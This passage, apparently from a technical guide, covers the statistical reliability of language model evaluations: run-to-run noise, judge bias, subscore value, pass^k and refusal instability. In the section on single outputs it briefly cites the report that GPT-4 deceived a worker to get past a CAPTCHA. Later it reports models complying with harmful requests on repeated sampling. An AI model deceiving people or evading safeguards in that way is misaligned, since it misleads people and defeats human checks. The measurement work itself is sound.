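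If all the run noise in the worked example likewise became stable differences on particular items, reliability on the same items would be 1 at every length, but the new-items column would stay at 0.89, 0.45 and 0.02. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points over three runs at temperature zero, and warns against using them to judge whether two models differ.

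Scores also become stable when a test is far too hard or too easy. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored zero on AIME'24 and AIME'25 in all ten of Hochlehnert and colleagues' runs. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) tested four models on AMC'23. The weakest scored 64.4% with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, and the strongest scored 96.9% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The strongest model's standard deviation was 3.7 points on AIME 2025, where it scored 67.1%.

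These stable scores provide little information about a model's ability. In the Rasch model, a standard model of test answers, the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty, so a small increase in ability, d, raises the success rate, p, by about p(1 − p) × d. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, the same quantity that makes an item noisy, p(1 − p), also makes it sensitive to ability. An item with a 99% success rate has a fifth of the standard deviation of one with a 50% success rate, but its success rate changes only a twenty-fifth as much when ability changes. Measuring ability equally precisely would take about 25 times as many of these easy items.

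### Errors that do not cancel out

The calculations so far assume that items vary independently within a run. If the errors on any two items have a correlation of c, the variance of the score is:

Var(score between runs) = (σ_run²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)c]

If run-to-run changes are correlated across items, the variance of the score between runs approaches σ_run² × c instead of zero as the number of items n grows, where σ_run² is the run-to-run variance of a single item and c is the correlation. With a σ_run² of 0.10, a correlation of only 0.01 would raise the score's standard deviation from 4.5 to 5.5 points for 50 items and from 1.4 to 3.5 points for 500. Adding more items could not bring it below 3.2 points. Two runs would disagree on 20% of the items with or without the correlation, so the flip rate cannot reveal it.

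The Llama 3.1 8B model's scores varied more than independent items would allow on GSM8K, as they had on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of 18.6 points between its best and worst runs, but the gap would be about 3 points if the items were independent. Hochlehnert and colleagues report another case on MATH500, where a trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 12.0% with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. With independent items, the standard deviation would be at most 1.5 points. In both cases something must have changed many answers at once, and a longer test would have done little to reduce that part of the noise.

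An LLM judge can introduce an error that affects all the items and also repeats from run to run. If a judge prefers one model's style, the preference affects that model's score on every question. Rerunning the same judge gives the same advantage again, so the ranking may look very reliable. For a ranking that should also hold with other judges, the preference counts as error, and Anand shows that it sets a ceiling on reliability. With one judge and unlimited items, the generalizability coefficient approaches:

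σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_mj²)

Here σ_m² is the variance between models, and σ_mj² is the variance from judges favoring particular models. Anand estimated the ceiling at 0.80 for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, when current judges scored each answer from 0 to 5. When judges instead compared two answers directly, the ceiling was 0.986 in a test with 11 systems.

In direct comparisons, the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A benchmark that always puts the new model's answer first would have this bias in every run, and adding items or reruns would make the score more precise without removing the bias. Showing each pair in both orders lets the biases cancel.

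## Testing whether subscale scores can be trusted

Most language model benchmarks report subscores for parts of the test as well as an overall score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of such benchmarks, counted 363 with subscores and 91 without. Subscores can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) grouped the questions in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into clusters and measured how evenly 36 models performed across the clusters. On benchmarks where performance was less even, such as the medical test PubMedQA, removing very similar questions often changed a model's overall accuracy significantly, so the original average had depended on the mix of questions.

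A subscale's score is noisier than the total score, and the subscale may measure the same ability as the other subscales. Before interpreting a score for a subject, risk category or trait, an evaluator should count the items behind it, estimate the score's reliability separately and check whether it provides information that the total doesn't.

### Counting items and estimating reliability

Suppose a safety test has 200 prompts in ten equal risk categories, and a model responds safely to 80% of them. For new prompts of the same kind, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points for the total score and 8.9 for a category of 20 prompts. Even if the model were equally safe in every category, its lowest category score would typically be about 66%, which a reader could easily mistake for a real weakness.

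One way to estimate a subscale's reliability is to split its items randomly in half, score every model on both halves and correlate the two sets of scores. The Spearman-Brown formula then adjusts the correlation to the subscale's full length. Taking the median over many random splits makes the result less dependent on any one split. Unlike rerunning the same items, this split-half method also counts noise from the choice of items as error.

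### Haberman's test

Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a way to decide whether a subscore is worth reporting. The true subscore is the average that a test-taker would get over endlessly many equivalent versions of the subscale. An evaluator can estimate it from the observed subscore, s, or from the total score, x:

estimate from the subscore = s̄ + r_s (s − s̄)

estimate from the total = s̄ + c (x − x̄)

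Here s̄ and x̄ are the averages over everyone tested, r_s is the reliability of the subscore, and c is the slope that best predicts true subscores from totals.

*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) uses a test for prospective teachers to show how estimates based on a subscore and on the total score can differ. The average mathematics subscore was 19.4 out of 30, with a reliability of 0.85. One candidate scored only 12 in mathematics but had a nearly average total. The estimate of that candidate's true mathematics subscore is 13.1 when based on the observed subscore and 18.3 when based on the total.

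Haberman's test compares how accurate the two estimates are across the whole group. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for one no better than giving everyone the average. For the subscore, PRMSE equals its reliability, r_s. For the total, it is:

PRMSE_total = ρ² × r_x

where ρ is the correlation between true subscores and true totals, and r_x is the reliability of the total. The subscore is worth reporting only if r_s is larger than PRMSE_total. On the teacher test, only mathematics passed:

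| Subject | PRMSE from the subscore | PRMSE from the total |
|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The total can predict science scores better than the science score itself because it has four times as many items. If people who know more science also tend to know more of everything else, the other 90 items carry information about science too. Sinharay and colleagues showed this by dividing the mathematics and science questions into three short forms with ten questions per subject. Science scores on one form correlated 0.42 with science scores on another, but 0.50 with that other form's total.

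A subscore can fail even if it has many items. In another example, a vocabulary subscale had 55 items and a reliability of 0.85, but the total score predicted the subscale's true score with a PRMSE of 0.87. Most of the test's items were in that subscale, so the total measured almost the same thing slightly better.

Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 educational tests, 16 of which had no subscore that passed. Simulations suggested that, to pass, a subscale needs roughly 20 items and a disattenuated correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscales. Disattenuation corrects for noise by dividing the observed correlation between two subscales by the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

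For planning a test, Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, derived an approximation from simulations:

r_s / PRMSE_total ≈ 1.15 + 0.51 r_s − 0.67 ρ_rest

Here ρ_rest is the disattenuated correlation between the subscale and the rest of the test. If the formula gives a value above 1, the subscore adds information. One subscale on a medical training exam had a reliability of 0.59 and a correlation of 0.82 with the rest, which gives 0.9. Another had a reliability of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.41, which gives 1.3.

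Language model evaluators usually have far fewer test-takers than educational testers. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that Haberman's method ignores sampling error in the numbers it uses. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to add significance tests. If two subscales have an observed correlation of 0.85 across 29 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.93. With so few models, it will be unclear whether many subscores add value.

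### Why reruns can make a meaningless subscale pass

Haberman's test can give different answers for the same items and for new ones. In the worked example from the previous section, the variance was 0.0025 for models' overall ability, 0.05 for stable differences on particular items and 0.10 for run noise. Suppose someone divides that 500-item test into ten subscales of 50 items at random, so that no subscale measures a distinct ability. The results for one subscale are:

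| Claim about | Runs | PRMSE from the subscore | PRMSE from the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 50 items | 1 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| The same 50 items | 2 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| New items of the same kind | 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| New items of the same kind | 2 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

With two runs, the random subscale passes as a measure of performance on the same items, because each model's strengths on those items recur, but it would fail as a measure of performance on new items even with unlimited reruns. A high rerun correlation for a "chemistry" score therefore doesn't show that the score measures chemistry ability. To show that, r_s has to be calculated from different items, as in the split-half method.

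### Differences and profiles

People often use subscores to say that a model is better at one subject than another. Such a difference can be much less reliable than either score. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the standard formula for two scores with equal variances, where r_1 and r_2 are their reliabilities and r_12 is the correlation between them:

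r_difference = (r_1 + r_2 − 2r_12) / (2 − 2r_12)

Suppose both subscales have a reliability of 0.9 and the correlation between them is 0.8. If each score has a variance of 1, its error variance is 0.1. Subtracting one score from the other adds their error variances, giving 0.2. It also removes most of what the two scores have in common, so the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8, or 0.4. Half of that is error, so the reliability of the difference is 0.5. If the correlation between the subscales were 0.5, it would be 0.8.

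The same thing happens with a profile, the pattern of high and low scores across several subscales. *Temporal stability and change in manifest intelligence scores* retested people after six months. The ability scores had an average retest correlation of 0.79 and an average correlation of 0.55 with one another, so the reliability of a profile was (0.79 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or 0.53. Agreement between the two sessions about each person's strengths and weaknesses was only fair, with a median kappa of about 0.3.

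Sinharay and colleagues' short forms show what this means for decisions. On one form, 384 people scored high in mathematics and low in science. On each of the other two forms, only 68% of them scored higher in mathematics than in science. Of 373 people with the opposite pattern, about half scored higher in science on the other forms. (The mathematics questions were easier on average, which partly explains why the first pattern recurred more often.)

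Like a single score, a difference score may have a low reliability coefficient only because the models hardly differ on it, as *Beyond classical metrics* points out. If every model's true score is 10 points lower in physics than in history, the coefficient is zero however precise the scores are. An evaluator who claims that a model is worse at physics needs the standard error of that model's gap. Calling the model's profile unusual requires evidence that the gap differs reliably between models.

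*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence on language model profiles. In the study, 33 models answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and stated their confidence in each answer. The study then measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

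Across models, overall scores on two random halves of the questions had a correlation of 0.868. Within a model, the profile of scores across six subject groups had a median correlation of only 0.157 between halves. The first figure reflects the order of the models and the second the shape of one model's profile, so they aren't directly comparable, but 0.157 is low. Each group had 250 questions, but the score depends on comparing right answers with wrong ones, and a typical model made only about 20 mistakes per group. When a score depends on a rare outcome, the number of times that outcome occurs matters more than the number of questions.

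Averaging over models gave a more dependable result. Confidence was most informative on applied and professional questions in all 500 simulated resamplings of the questions. Cacioli therefore reports the pattern for models as a group and warns against interpreting the profiles of individual models.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject areas. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested whether those areas measure distinct abilities. They used the text-only multiple-choice questions, about a fifth of the benchmark, and removed 85 that every model got wrong. The total score on the remaining 428 questions had a split-half reliability of about 0.96 across 29 models.

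If physics questions measured a separate physics ability, the same models would tend to do well on all of them. Sharma and colleagues tested for this with principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in which models got each question right. The subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the first three patterns. In data simulated with a single ability, the labels explained an average of 3.1% by chance, and a result had to exceed 4.2% to be significant.

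With only 29 models, such a test could miss real differences, so Sharma and colleagues also simulated data in which groups of subjects depended on two or three separate abilities. The table shows how often two of their statistics detected the separate abilities. Ranges cover the simulations with two and three abilities.

| Correlation between the abilities | Variance explained by subject labels | Rank correlation between subjects |
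|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (one ability, so false alarms) | 5% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 33–37% | 13–14% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 26–31% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 50–56% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80–97% |

The clustering test would usually have found abilities with a correlation of 0.8 or less, but it couldn't rule out weaker differences.

The rank correlations, by contrast, suggest that the models' rankings vary across subjects somewhat more than a single ability predicts. The median correlation between rankings on two subjects was 0.43, compared with an average of 0.68 in simulations with one ability, and only 0.6% of those simulations gave a value that low. A median of 0.43 would be typical if the models had separate abilities that correlated at 0.5 to 0.6, but the clustering test should almost certainly have detected those abilities. None of the simulated structures explains both results. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subject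 scores don't support claims about distinct capabilities, although small differences may exist.

Short subscales are another reason for caution. Engineering had only 18 questions, and the average model got about two of them right. If those questions were as informative as the rest of the test, the Spearman-Brown formula would give the engineering score a reliability of about 0.50. The score would then pass Haberman's test only if the correlation between true engineering scores and true total scores were below about 0.72. For mathematics, which had 78 questions, the same calculation gives a reliability of 0.81 and a correlation limit of 0.92, which is easier to meet.

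The total score's reliability of 0.96 also has limits. The 29 models range from small open models to Claude Opus 4.7, and precision fell sharply for the two or three strongest. Each model answered every question once, at temperature zero where possible, so the study did not measure how much scores vary between runs.

### When the parts disagree

The composite in *Safety Under Scaffolding* ranked models poorly, with a generalizability coefficient of 0.251, even though its four safety benchmarks had 500 to 817 items each. That was enough items to keep the standard error of any one score to about 2 points.

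The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses the right requests. The published estimates imply that overall safety varied between models with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while models' strengths and weaknesses on individual benchmarks varied by roughly 8 points. Averaging four benchmarks reduces the 8 points to about 4, which is still larger than the overall differences the composite is meant to measure. Even with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, the projected coefficient was only 0.51.

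The same scaffold also affected models differently. A scaffold that splits a question into smaller tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy benchmark by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A composite score averages out such changes, but a company choosing between the two models would want to know about them.

Adding a sixth model gave a coefficient of 0.37, but the confidence interval still ran from 0 to 0.89. The data give no good reason to rely on a safety composite, though they don't prove that one is unreliable.

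Adding subscales together improves reliability only when they share a signal. The subjects in Humanity's Last Exam appear to share most of their signal, so the total score is more reliable than the subject scores. The safety benchmarks share much less, so separate scores are more useful for them. In Haberman's terms, a low correlation between the true subscore and the true total lowers PRMSE_total, which makes the subscore easier to justify.

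### Rerun studies by subscale

Few studies report how stable subject or risk-category scores are when a model answers the same items again. Wang and colleagues published test-retest figures for 63 combinations of system and benchmark, but reported only one figure per system for MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Their results suggest that subscales could differ a lot in stability. With GPT-5.3 Instant through the API, two runs agreed on 99.7% of items in ARC, a school science test, but on only 84.6% in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge.

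Cacioli reran one model, GLM-5, after three months. Of the answers to the 598 questions common to both runs, 98.5% were right both times or wrong both times. The confidence scores for the six subjects had a correlation of 0.75 between runs, but only 0.157 between halves of the questions. One model and six subjects are weak evidence, but we would expect this gap if much of a model's profile across subjects depends on the particular questions.

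Questionnaire studies more often report rerun results for each subscale. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found high repeatability overall but lower values for several measures of extraversion and thinking style. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between runs for every trait scale.

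Evaluators who have item-level results from several runs can fill this gap without collecting more data. They can apply the item-level method for run noise to each category separately and publish the standard error next to each subscore.

### More items, merged categories and shrinkage

The simplest way to make a subscale more reliable is to add items. Raising its reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 takes about four times as many items, assuming the new ones are as good as the old ones, which they may not be. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured the signal-to-noise ratio of MMLU's subjects, which compares how well a subject separates models with how much its scores fluctuate during training. The best 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test. Half of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Fixing or removing bad questions may therefore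 help more than writing new ones. Extra items also won't make a subscale distinct if it measures the same ability as the rest of the test.

Merging categories increases the number of items per score without more testing. Sinharay and colleagues give the example of combining "Physics: theory" and "Physics: applications" into one physics score. The merged score is more reliable but less specific, and merging only makes sense if the parts measure similar things. Combining a model's refusals of weapons questions with its refusals of medical questions could hide a serious failure in one of the two categories.

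Shrinkage keeps the categories but moves each noisy score towards what the rest of the data would predict. Haberman's version combines the subscore and the total:

estimate = s̄ + a(s − s̄) + b(x − x̄)

The weights a and b depend on the reliabilities, standard deviations and correlations of the scores. For mathematics on the teacher test they were 0.62 and 0.11, so the candidate with 12 points got an estimate of 14.4. The combined estimates had PRMSEs of 0.79 to 0.87 across the four subjects, and in each subject they were more accurate than estimates from the subscore or the total alone.

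Shrunken scores are harder to explain, because a model's chemistry score depends partly on its answers about history. The weights and averages also depend on which models are in the group, so adding new models can change the scores of models already in it.

Shrinkage is riskier for safety tests because it makes an unusual model look more ordinary, even though it reduces the average error across a group. Suppose the average safety score in a category is 80% and the subscore has a reliability of 0.5. A model that scores 60% would get an estimate of 70% from its subscore alone, and a higher one if the estimate also used its good results in other categories. If the weakness is real, the adjusted score understates it. An evaluator who sees a score this low should run more prompts from that category and publish the raw score with its standard error alongside any adjusted one.

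## Testing single items and single verdicts

Some decisions depend on a single item, so its noise can't be averaged out across other items. A developer who trains a model on preference labels uses each verdict separately to indicate which of two answers to a prompt is better. A regression test reruns fixed cases after an update to find any that used to pass and now fail. A safety reviewer may flag a single conversation.

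Software engineers call a test flaky if it can pass and then fail on the same code. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that tests of agents behave similarly. Suppose an agent solves a task in 80% of attempts. Even if an update changes nothing, there is a 16% chance that the agent will pass the task before the update and fail it afterward. In a suite of 50 such tasks, about eight will look like new failures.

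People also quote single outputs as evidence of how models behave. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes research on scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing its own goals) for relying on anecdotes. One well-known anecdote is the report that GPT-4 tried to hire and deceive a worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. One output can show that a behavior is possible, but not how common it is. A behavior with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. A quoted example is therefore much more informative when it is reported with the number of attempts.

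### Rerunning one judge on 500 prompts

Yorke measured how often single verdicts change, using 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0 and stored answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. A fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and chose one of five verdicts each time. Yorke coded the verdicts from −2 to 2 and averaged the two scores for each pair. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a win for o3-mini, and zero as a tie.

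Across the three unchanged runs in October 2026, the overall score moved by about one point while 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome, with a weighted kappa of 0.763. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed, 56 in favor of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favor of o3-mini. The net change of seven prompts is about what chance would produce. The small movement in the score was still enough to change GPT-4.1 mini's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Under Arena-Hard's own scoring method, it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models in the three runs.

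Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. If the judge calls a tie in one order and slightly prefers one answer in the other order, the average is 0.5 and the prompt counts as a win, so a one-step change in one verdict can turn a tie into a win. This rule explains only a small part of the instability, because 19.3% of prompts still changed when half-point averages counted as ties.

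Changes were much more common when the judge had little or no preference. Yorke took each prompt's margin, the size of its average verdict, from one run and counted changes between the other two:

| Margin | Prompts that changed outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 (strongest preference) | 5.5% |

Someone collecting preference labels could use this pattern to decide which prompts to judge again. A verdict with a margin of 1.5 or 2 will probably recur, but a tie or a half-point win is a weak predictor of the next run's verdict.

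*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) also found that disagreements between runs were concentrated on close calls. Four judges each compared or scored stored answers ten times at temperature zero. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of the comparisons in an older version of Arena-Hard. On the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These figures imply that its verdict changed on about 12% of comparisons, and that the ten verdicts on each of those typically split about 8 to 2 or 7 to 3.

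On the two benchmarks of paired answers, judges changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts from one run to the next, well below Yorke's 21.2%. Yorke chose two models with similar scores, which produces many close comparisons, and combined two verdicts for each outcome. Ayyagari's Arena-Hard comparisons set recent models against a 2023 version of GPT-4, so many of them were probably one-sided. The lowest figure, for Claude Haiku 4.5, may be too low, since Ayyagari did not prevent caching and notes that occasional stored responses would reduce the measured rates. In a pilot with 80 prompts and two Gemini models, Haiku 4.5 changed 2.9% of its verdicts.

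### Why the most repeatable judge may not be the most accurate

Yorke also varied the judge's instructions. The judge used either Arena-Hard's criteria or criteria that put accuracy first, and either explained its reasoning before the verdict or gave only the verdict label. Four of the eight setups also told the judge that the task was coding assistance. The other four gave these results:

| Criteria | Output | Prompts that changed on a rerun | Ties |
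|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard's | Reasoning, then verdict | 21.2% | 18.5% |
| Accuracy first | Reasoning, then verdict | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Arena-Hard's | Verdict only | 5.6% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy first | Verdict only | 2.0% | 52.7% |

In the most repeatable setup, the judge called a tie on more than half of the prompts. A judge that called every comparison a tie would never change its verdict, but it would be useless. When a judge gives only a label, two runs have fewer tokens on which to diverge, so the verdict can repeat more often without being better. Under Arena-Hard's criteria, the verdict-only instructions also dropped the steps in which the judge writes its own answer and looks for mistakes. These steps may make the judge more accurate as well as less repeatable.

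Yorke had no known correct verdicts to compare against for most prompts, so the experiment cannot show which setup was most accurate. One programming prompt came with three worked examples, so Yorke ran the submitted programs on them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, and o3-mini's passed all three. In May 2026, the judge nevertheless gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. It reversed its verdict when the test was repeated in August, although the provider might have changed the model in the meantime. If the judge had repeated its May verdict, it would have been more reliable on this item but wrong both times.

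On three other prompts, both models' answers passed Yorke's checks, but the winner depended on the setup. Yorke suggests that training on such labels might teach a model more about presentation than quality, though the study did not test this.

A more consistent model can be less accurate. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then to judge whether their own output had it. Models whose judgments matched their outputs more often also reproduced more physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. This kind of consistency differs from agreement between reruns, and a correlation across ten models doesn't show that one causes the other, but the result is still a good reason to check accuracy separately.

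### pass@k and pass^k

For agent tasks, two measures describe what happens over several attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent solved a task in c of n runs, the standard estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose an agent solves a task in six of ten runs. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of the runs. Four of these choices contain only failures, so pass@3, the share with at least one success, is 97%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 17%.

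pass@k is useful when something can check the attempts and keep a good one, as automated tests can for code. If every attempt reaches a customer, pass^k is more relevant. It isn't a pure measure of consistency, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent and has a pass^k of zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore defines outcome consistency separately, so that repeated failure also counts as consistent.

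When k is close to n, the estimates for a single task are very noisy. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. The formula gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 17%. The formula is correct on average over many sets of ten trials, but any one set can give only 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. For one task, it's safer to estimate an interval for the success rate and raise both ends to the power k.

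That calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that they often aren't. For example, a slow server could cause several attempts in a row to fail.

Averaging over many tasks makes the estimates much more stable. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both measures from their ten runs of SWE-bench Verified. The rows marked "if equal" show what the measures would be if the agent had the same chance of success on every task.

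| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| – if equal | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| – if equal | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

DeepSWE-preview solved fewer than half as many tasks in every one of five attempts as it did in a single attempt. However, its results on many tasks were stable. In five attempts, it would fail every time on 47% of the tasks and succeed every time on 15.5%, leaving 37% with mixed results. For Devstral-2, 27% would have mixed results, and a single run cannot show which tasks these are for either model.

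Retrying still helped at temperature zero. At that setting, Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym gained 24.9 points from one attempt to five, the largest gain among all 12 configurations.

### One task, three very different scores

Partial credit can reveal differences between runs that a pass-or-fail result hides. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 106 office tasks in real business software. An agent earns points for each part of a task it completes, and the software returns to the same starting state before every run.

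One task was to handle an employee's grievance across several applications. In three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 6, 19 and 0 of the 28 points. In the best run, it completed the personnel records, two expenses and three follow-up tasks. Shi and colleagues attribute differences like these to early choices that can use up the steps available for the rest of the task, such as which application to open first.

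On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro got the same low score, 0.10, every time. None of these runs completed its whole task, so a strict pass-or-fail score would have recorded every run as a failure for all three models.

These are illustrative cases, and most tasks probably varied less. Across four models and the whole benchmark, the best of three runs scored about 8 points higher on average than a single run. If the noise is roughly normal, that gap implies a typical standard deviation of about 10 points per task, compared with 35 for Claude on the grievance task.

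### Reporting a success rate with an interval

To test a single item, an evaluator should run it n times under the same conditions, count the successes c, and report the success rate p̂ = c/n with an interval. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), the same as for a score on n items with equal chances of success. If the true success rate is 0.5, ten runs give a standard error of 0.16 and 100 runs give 0.05. The usual interval of about two standard errors on either side works badly near 0 and 1. After ten successes in ten runs, the estimated standard error is zero, although ten runs cannot prove that the item never fails. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

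[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Five successes in ten runs give an interval from 24% to 76%, and ten out of ten give 72% to 100%.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a regression testing method, uses this interval to give one of three verdicts. A task passes if the whole interval is at or above a required success rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. If the required rate is 85%, a task with 45 successes in 50 runs is inconclusive, because the interval is 79% to 96%. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the success rate is still 90%, but the interval narrows to about 85% to 93% and the task just passes. The evaluator should fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the task passes makes a false pass more likely.

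Comparing an item before and after an update takes even more data. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs before the update and five of ten after it, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.14, so this large drop could be chance. In a large suite, some items will show large drops by chance. Rerunning those items and judging them only on the new runs removes this selection effect.

Pooling the evidence across tasks is a more efficient way to test whether the whole suite has become less dependable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare which tasks an agent solves in every run under two settings, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the number of successes on each task. The Wilcoxon test can also detect a task that improves from two successes in five runs to four.

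For rare failures, the hardest result to interpret is a perfect record. If an item fails with probability f, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave plausible:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of a clean record if the true failure rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
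| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |

After 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. That could mean many failures for an item that many people will use.

### Refusals and harmful answers

Safety tests often send each harmful request once and record whether the model refused. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, at four temperatures with five seeds each. A judge labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 answers.

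That range includes changes caused by temperature and counts a request even if only one label in 20 differed, so it isn't comparable with Yorke's 21.2% between two runs. The table shows the share of requests whose label varied across the five seeds at each temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
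| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Some of this variation came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge labeled them inconsistently for nine of those requests. For Llama, this happened with only one of 643 requests. Many other changes were between a refusal and partial help. Counting partial help as a refusal reduced the average share of unstable requests from 24.9% to 11.4%.

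The instability also depended on the type of request. In the Llama analysis, at least five of the 20 labels differed from the most common label for 89% of the copyright requests but for none of the 15 self-harm requests. The overall figures therefore partly reflect uncertainty about reproducing copyrighted text, which many people would consider less dangerous than fulfilling the other requests.

Larsen recommends one sample per request at temperature zero, where a single label matched the majority label of five samples for 98.7% of requests with Llama. At temperature 1, it matched for 90.3%. Both figures slightly overstate agreement because the majority includes the label being tested. A majority label is a poor summary of safety, because a model that complies one time in five would count as refusing, but a user could ask again. Larsen found at least one full compliance in 454 of the 3,504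 combinations of model and request. Among those, the median expected number of attempts to get a compliant answer was two.

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) compared three samples per prompt with as many as 100. In a first test of a small Gemma model, about 5.5% of answers failed at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. The main test used about 225 prompts and four models, including GPT-4o. At temperature 0, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three samples. With more samples, models failed intermittently on many prompts that had looked safe, and on some they alternated between refusing and complying.

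Broadwater also reports that the estimated failure probability rose with the number of samples before leveling off, and concludes that small samples underestimate risk. If answers are independent, the expected share of failures is the same for three samples as for 100, but the share of prompts that have failed at least once grows with the number of samples. Three samples per prompt can therefore estimate an average failure rate fairly well when there are many prompts, but they cannot show that a particular prompt is safe.

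None of the models in these two studies is close to the current frontier, so their failure rates may not apply to newer systems. With any model, though, a few clean answers don't prove that a prompt will never produce a harmful one. An evaluator making a claim about one harmful prompt should test it at the temperature users will get and report the number of harmful answers and the number of attempts.

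## Checking what a stable questionnaire score reflects

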